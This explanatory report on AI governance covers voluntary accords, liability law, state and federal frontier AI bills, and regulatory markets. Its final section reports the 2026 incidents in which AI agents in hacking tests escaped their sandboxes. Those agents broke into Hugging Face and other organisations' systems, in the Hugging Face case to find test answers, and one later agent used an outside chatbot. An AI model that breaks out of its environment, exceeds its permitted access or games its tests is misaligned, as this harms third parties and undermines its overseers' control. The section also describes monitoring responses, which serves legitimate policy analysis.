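A shared limit needs a measure that competitors trust. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

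To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each of the N words, or parts of words, that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The calculation takes little compute, produces a single number, and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers.

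OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which thezvi welcomed. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as programming. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay below the limit while its model grew more dangerous.

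These are serious objections to using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of specific dangerous skills, although each additional test would give the companies something else to disagree about. Even without a law, the exchange led two fierce competitors to publish figures on the same measure.

### Whether the largest companies are writing their own rules

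Critics of the slowdown proposals suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would keep new companies out, and that a joint slowdown would let the current leaders cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares the idea to the cartels that the US government let industries form in the 1930s to keep prices up. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

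Arithmetic supports part of this charge. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, the cost would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate of $68 billion a year, but 10% of revenue for a start-up that brought in $200 million. A legislature could avoid this by applying the rules only to the most capable models, but a start-up that hoped to build such a model would still face the cost.

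The charge fits the accord less well, since the accord places no duty on non-signatories. A more plausible complaint is that the signatories obtained rules too weak to burden them. Companies had already pressed for the government review under Trump's June order to last 14 days instead of the 30 it finally allowed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the August framework stayed private.

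Amodei replies that he wants a minimum standard that others can raise. Under his November proposals, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the new rules would remain liable for harm it caused. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also accepted a delay and outside scrutiny that its competitors have not. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on the supply of chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

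A rule can be good when the motives behind it are mixed. A requirement to let qualified outsiders inspect a dangerous model, for example, could be worth having even if it also helped Anthropic. The proposed antitrust waiver deserves more suspicion because it would let the companies agree among themselves on terms that affect customers and smaller competitors. A government could limit the danger by restricting the waiver to specific safety topics, sending an official to every meeting and publishing the companies' agreements.

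Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### When a promise gains force

A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences that the company did not intend. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, so a company that advertises a safety practice it has abandoned may be breaking the law, even though it never had to adopt the practice. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this rule at the federal level, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook paid no fine then but accepted a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

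This works best when the promise is specific and customers rely on it. If a developer tells hospitals that an outside auditor tests every model before release, but released the last three without an audit, a regulator can point to a clearly false statement. A phrase such as "employee-like access" is harder to enforce, because OpenAI can argue about what it means and few people chose ChatGPT because of it. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Wang and colleagues recommend instead that governments insist on a definite goal for each commitment and state what evidence would prove that a company had met it.

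Legislation can also make companies' existing promises enforceable, as California's SB 53 does for published safety frameworks. If a signatory of the White House accord put its January standards into that framework, California could hold the company to them, but it probably could not if the company kept them in a separate internal document. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them separate. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

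Amodei does not think promises are enough. According to InfoCom, he welcomed the accord but argued that one company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary commitments. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". However, Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap.

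A legislature that later wanted to turn the accord into law would need to know which controls had worked, what the auditors had found and how much the audits had cost. The companies will have that information by the end of 2027 if they keep their promises, but the accord does not require them to share it.

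## Statutory duties and liability for harm

A legislature can bind a developer without the developer's agreement. A statutory duty to test a model applies before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can enforce it even if no accident follows. Liability applies after an injury, when the victim sues, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

### How liability encourages care

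Most injury claims rest on negligence. The victim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test of carelessness that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If c is the cost, L is the possible loss and r is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of that loss, a company is careless to skip the precaution when

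c < r × L

Suppose there is a 4% chance that criminals will use a developer's model to cause $2 billion of damage, and that $10 million of extra testing would cut that chance to 3%. The testing would prevent $20 million of damage on average, twice what it costs. If a developer that skips the testing must pay for the damage that testing would have prevented, the developer saves $10 million on average by testing.

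Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The developer in the example would still test, because testing would reduce its expected costs from $80 million to $60 million. But if the release would bring in only $40 million, a strictly liable developer would cancel it, whereas a developer liable only for negligence would test the model, release it and leave the public to bear the remaining risk. The economist Steven Shavell drew attention to this difference in 1980.

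Product liability is a form of strict liability that also requires a defect. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. In practice, proving a defect can bring back some of the argument about care. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which means comparing costs and benefits much as Hand did.

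### Where the incentive fails

The calculation assumes that victims can prove their case and that the company can pay. The table shows what the $10 million test is worth to the developer when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Expected saving from the test | Worth $10 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims always recover the full $2 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| The developer can pay only $500 million | $5 million | No |
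| Victims can prove causation in 30% of cases | $6 million | No |
| Both problems together | $1.5 million | No |

A developer that can pay only $500 million loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $500 million one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. The test would be worth its cost only to a developer that could pay at least $1 billion. The largest developers could pay for a $2 billion disaster, but none could pay for one that cost trillions.

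Causation is hard to prove when criminals have used several models, or when a suicide has many possible causes. Negligence law adds a less obvious difficulty, because a court normally asks whether the company's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In the example, the test would lower the chance of an accident from 4% to 3%, so it would prevent only one accident in four. Every claim would therefore fail, and the developer would pay nothing, unless the evidence showed that the test would have prevented that particular accident. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim has to connect the harm to the model, not to the missing test.

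A court can award damages for irreversible harm, such as a death, but cannot undo it. Liability improves safety partly because judgments over early accidents serve as warnings to other companies. If the first accident is a catastrophe, that warning comes too late, and there may be no company left to sue. These limits are the main reason governments require nuclear operators and drug makers to take precautions in advance.

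The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make up for these gaps by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a $2 billion disaster would leave $1.5 billion unpaid, and nine small accidents with the same cause happen for every disaster. Adding about $167 million to the damages for each small accident would restore the missing incentive. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If each small accident did $10 million of damage, the limit would be about $90 million. A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, although insurers limit their cover too.

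### Character.AI and the ability to pay

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that he had believed he was in love with one of the chatbots, and that the lawsuit alleged the company neither offered help nor told his mother when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product.

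In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with five families. The amounts are not public. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements had been neither finalized nor paid by then. Bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against a company and make its victims wait for payment alongside its other creditors.

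Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated in court papers that its assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million. In December it chose two buyers. A new company backed by a venture fund would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The two cash payments total less than 5% of the 2023 valuation.

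The company had already lost much of its value when its staff left. Google licensed the technology and rehired the founders in 2024, and Disney hired most of the remaining employees in September 2026. A bankruptcy court can sell a company's software, but it cannot transfer the engineers to a buyer. A high valuation is therefore poor evidence that an AI company could pay for a disaster a few years later.

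The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and also blamed the price of computing power and talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It might have failed even without the lawsuits. But executives who expect their company to run out of money anyway have even less reason to fear a judgment that will arrive after they have left.

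The families may still recover money from Google, because Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against other defendants. Character.AI introduced new limits for minors while facing the lawsuits, which also helped persuade California's legislators to pass rules for chatbots.

The bankruptcy also gave public officials a chance to bargain, because their objections could delay a sale that the company badly needed. State attorneys general objected to any sale of children's conversations, and the buyer of the app will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general were still dissatisfied in early December, when they asked the judge to postpone the hearing on the sales by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

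### Other injury lawsuits in the United States

States have sued Character.AI too. Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that the company's chatbots had led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The states were negotiating a settlement with the company when it filed for bankruptcy.

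Adam Raine's parents filed the best-known case against OpenAI in August 2025. That November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits filed that month alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI can probably pay damages, so these cases would test the law on causation better than the Character.AI cases did if they reach a verdict.

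California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks to protect the public, not to compensate one victim. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state called the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. A private victim suing for negligence would have to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

A settlement can spare a family years in court, but it leaves open whether a chatbot is a defective product. The next family must argue the point again, and developers learn less about what the law expects of them. Fiss argued against settlement partly for this reason.

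New safety statutes can make later claims easier to prove, because in many US states breaking a safety law is evidence of negligence. Adam's Law, for example, requires companies to limit children to two hours a day on a companion chatbot unless a parent changes the setting, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A family whose child spent six hours a day with a chatbot could point to that limit instead of relying only on expert opinion about what a careful company would have done.

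### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes product liability claims easier to prove. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet.

Suppose that an AI health app recommends the wrong dose of insulin and a patient falls ill. If the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant test records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. It also cannot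 avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later from one of its own updates.

This deals with much of the causation problem, but the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they never use for work. A hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of computers that an AI agent had damaged, although an injured patient could sue.

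Developers also have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Frontier developers may rely on this often, since nobody fully understands how their models work. However, the defence fails if science could have revealed the defect at any time while the developer controlled the product, even if the developer did not know about it. A company that keeps updating a model therefore has to keep up with research on its dangers. Member states may remove the defence for specific categories of products.

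The directive does less about companies that cannot pay. It prohibits national caps on liability but does not require insurance. Governments may set up compensation schemes for the victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

The directive's effect will also vary between countries at first, because each must write it into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a time.

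A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have given access to evidence about high-risk systems to people who had to prove fault, and would have let courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore governs most losses outside the product rules, such as those of a business wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

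### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to prevent catastrophes. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

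| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
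| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws regulate how a company manages risk but do not set a maximum level of risk. Each developer decides in its own framework how much risk it will tolerate, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as long as it does not mislead the public about what it does.

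The penalties are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would not persuade a developer to spend $10 million on testing even if the state were certain to detect the breach. Bad publicity and higher fines for repeated violations add some pressure. But victims cannot sue under the California or Illinois law when a developer breaks its safety duties, so they would have to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

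Illinois has gone furthest on inspection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that auditors have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules settle several matters that the White House accord left open, such as what auditors may see and whether the public can read their findings.

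Illinois still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The audit also mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

### How far fixed rules are negotiated

Companies have influenced these laws considerably. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills and other frameworks as they stood in June 2026. It finds that the most demanding bills failed and the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law.

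Later bills and drafts omitted or weakened several strict provisions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in the comparison includes that duty. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed too great a risk. California's legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

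Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement, with changes. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a state agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation. Legislators also delayed the law's main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it 110 to 0.

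The theory of fallback outcomes helps explain this pattern. Legislators learned from the veto of SB 1047 that a bill could fail after strong industry opposition, so they had reason to accept less the next time. Companies also had reason to compromise, because another state might pass something stricter.

However, the resemblance between the laws and industry practice does not prove that companies dictated the terms. CSIS attributes it to "coevolution", in which the same experts, campaigners and companies advised several governments at once. Some practices may have become law because they were sensible. The laws can also improve the behaviour of companies that lag behind. CSIS cites a 2025 review in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks.

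Unlike an agreement, a statute binds the companies it covers without their consent, even if it was heavily negotiated. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's code, but it cannot opt out of SB 53. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audits in Illinois, but its members must comply if the law covers them. The public can also vote against legislators who weakened a bill, but it could not vote against the drafters of the EU's code.

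### The contest over federal law

The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan pair of members developed from a draft they published in June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In mid-September, its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December.

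The most disputed part of the plan is preemption. For three years, federal law would replace state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. A single set of rules would be cheaper to follow than fifty, so preemption is one of the most valuable things Congress can offer developers in return for stricter duties. If Congress trades it for duties the companies already meet, it will have little left to bargain with.

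Illinois law avoids duplication in a milder way. It lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule is at least as demanding on incident reporting and audits.

Senators have discussed a broader "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. CNA reported in September that negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. A duty of care could cover dangers legislators had not foreseen, but courts and regulators would have to decide what it required. Its effect would also depend on whether victims or only the government could sue for a breach. In October a House Democrat separately proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems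 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026).

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill circulated by Anthropic that includes duties to test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo regular outside review. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

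This would give developers more protection than they had in June, when the department restricted two Anthropic models under export law. Review by a judge would guard against favouritism. But the government might struggle to prove that a new kind of danger was near, and a model could spread widely while the parties argued. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, whereas Amodei's November proposals would let states go further than federal law.

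### Safe harbours

A safe harbour shields a company from liability or penalties if it has met stated conditions. OpenAI supported an unusually generous one in an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would be shielded from liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

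A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill would thus let a developer gain protection from lawsuits through a negotiated agreement.

Such protection can be a useful bargaining tool. If liability would cost a developer $20 million on average, the developer should accept safety measures costing up to $20 million in return for immunity. SB 3444 requires much less. A developer could leave the $10 million test out of its protocol, follow the protocol and owe nothing if the disaster happened. The protection would apply only to the largest disasters, where the need for precaution is greatest.

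A safe harbour with stricter conditions would be easier to defend. For instance, a legislature could require an independent audit and enough insurance to compensate victims. It could also treat compliance as strong evidence of care instead of granting complete immunity, so a victim could still win by proving the company had ignored an obvious danger. Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 without a liability shield, and the law preserves the rights victims already had.

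### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most frontier AI laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. Computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to danger, because developers can make a smaller model more capable through better training methods or by giving it longer to work on each problem. It is also hard for outsiders to verify. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models, from OpenAI and xAI, above the 10²⁶ threshold. No Anthropic model was on that list, although the company had already announced Mythos.

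Entity-based regulation covers a company because of its size or activities and imposes duties on the whole business. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for this approach in 2025. A regulator could examine how a company protects its secrets, who can stop a project and how staff use unreleased models. Rules that apply only once a model goes on sale can miss these matters, and an accident can happen before then. Research spending is also easier to check than computing power, because it appears in a company's accounts.

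Existing laws mix the two approaches. The three states first identify a frontier model and then reserve most duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on research but sold nothing would escape those duties. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover this laboratory, because it includes developers of very large models with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

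Entity-based regulation can miss a small company that builds something dangerous. California's governor gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. A legislature could let the regulator add such companies to the list, much as the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. That would cover some of them, but only after officials had noticed them.

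### Regulatory markets

Governments may lack the staff and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market for regulation instead. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to meet it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the target, and could withdraw the regulator's licence if they did not.

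Suppose one private regulator requires audits costing $20 million a year, while another achieves the same accident rate with automatic monitoring that costs $8 million. Developers would choose the second and save $12 million. A government agency that had written the audits into its rules might take years to discover the cheaper method.

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations are a more limited version of this idea, since they would review developers but not necessarily write the rules. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted a similar model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central regulator. It proposes voluntary certification by a private body, with certified developers protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model.

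Competition for clients could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. In Europe, the private body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits in advance. A private AI regulator might lose a third of its income if one client left, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to compete for.

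Hadfield and Clark rely on the public target to prevent this, because a lenient regulator would miss the target and lose its licence. That could work for frequent problems such as data leaks, but not for rare disasters. If lax rules raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% under good rules. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator by near misses, surprise inspections and the quality of its tests, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to replace.

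## How each approach responded to the 2026 agent escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Over the next five months, the two companies responded, as did one of the hacked organisations, a campaign group, state and federal officials, and the European Commission. Because they responded to the same events, we can compare what each obtained and how long it took.

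### The escapes

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards that protect its public products, to find the limits of the models' ability. Agents that should have worked separately shared information, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

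Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company that cannot detect its own agents' escapes depends on victims to report them.

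OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

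Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. It had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, regulators and courts would probably not have heard of these incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic later found a fourth.

### What the companies did voluntarily

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the model that had led the intrusion and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company also began to require automatic monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during training and tests in which they could use tools.

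OpenAI already had such a monitoring system but had not applied it to the tests that went wrong. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. But it could still help a plaintiff in a negligence case, because it suggests that OpenAI already had a precaution that might have prevented the harm.

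On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, so the outside analysis left out the weeks when the company had its best chance to prevent the attack.

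OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the review, also received regular briefings on the new controls. OpenAI did not say whether the committee had ordered the training pause or any of the controls, so outsiders can't tell whether it made decisions or mainly heard about them.

One of OpenAI's new rules is specific enough to check. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

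If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken its own rule within a month, or it may have classed the alert as less than severe, in which case the rule did not apply. Even a voluntary promise, if it includes a number, gives an investigator something to compare with the company's records.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly demanded that OpenAI release the complete records of its agents' actions so that researchers could study them. He also demanded that it provide $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences against similar attacks. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

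In early August Delangue told CNN that the companies were having "good talks". He also said that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview.

OpenAI did give Hugging Face some help, working with it on the investigation and admitting it to a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI models' hacking skills. OpenAI's August report also quoted some of the agents' messages, far less than the complete records. There was still no public agreement on the computing power.

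Bargaining theory helps explain this modest result. Delangue ruled out a lawsuit, which gave OpenAI less to lose by refusing him. A court might not have awarded anything close to $100 million, because Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. His main remaining leverage was publicity, and OpenAI had already received most of the bad publicity when it admitted what had happened.

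Delangue also described the attack as a problem for the whole field. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers instead blamed human error in setting up the tests. Sharing data and computing power makes sense if every developer faces the same new danger, but if one company was careless, it makes more sense for that company to pay. OpenAI later made an argument similar to Delangue's in its reply to California's lawsuit.

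Most of the other victims had even less bargaining power. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Anthropic said it was helping the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, but did not name them or mention any payment.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. State officials therefore relied on older, more general laws.

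In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, one of the 15, issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's office, 2026). Delaware and California, whose officials had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring, also issued subpoenas, and California sued on 16 November.

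California's investigation uncovered facts that OpenAI had not made public. By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had reported to the state. Many of the 80 may have been minor, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, though he has sued only OpenAI.

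#### The LASST lawsuit

A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI in September, seven weeks before the state did. LASST is not seeking damages but wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering computer systems without permission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it develops AI (ABC News, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

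Since Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit, LASST has to show that the attack harmed LASST itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing an insurer. If the argument succeeds again, public interest groups could sue AI developers even when the direct victims prefer to negotiate.

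LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes that defence, but the rest of the case still has to be proved. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law, which applies to people who act knowingly, and no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

#### Federal responses

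The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry over the summer, using its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and had reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

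The FTC can more easily act against misleading claims about safety tests than against the attack itself. To prove an unfair practice, the agency must show substantial injury to consumers, which is harder when the main victim is another technology company.

On 30 September, several senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026). Existing federal hacking law mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so it may not cover a company whose agents broke in against its wishes.

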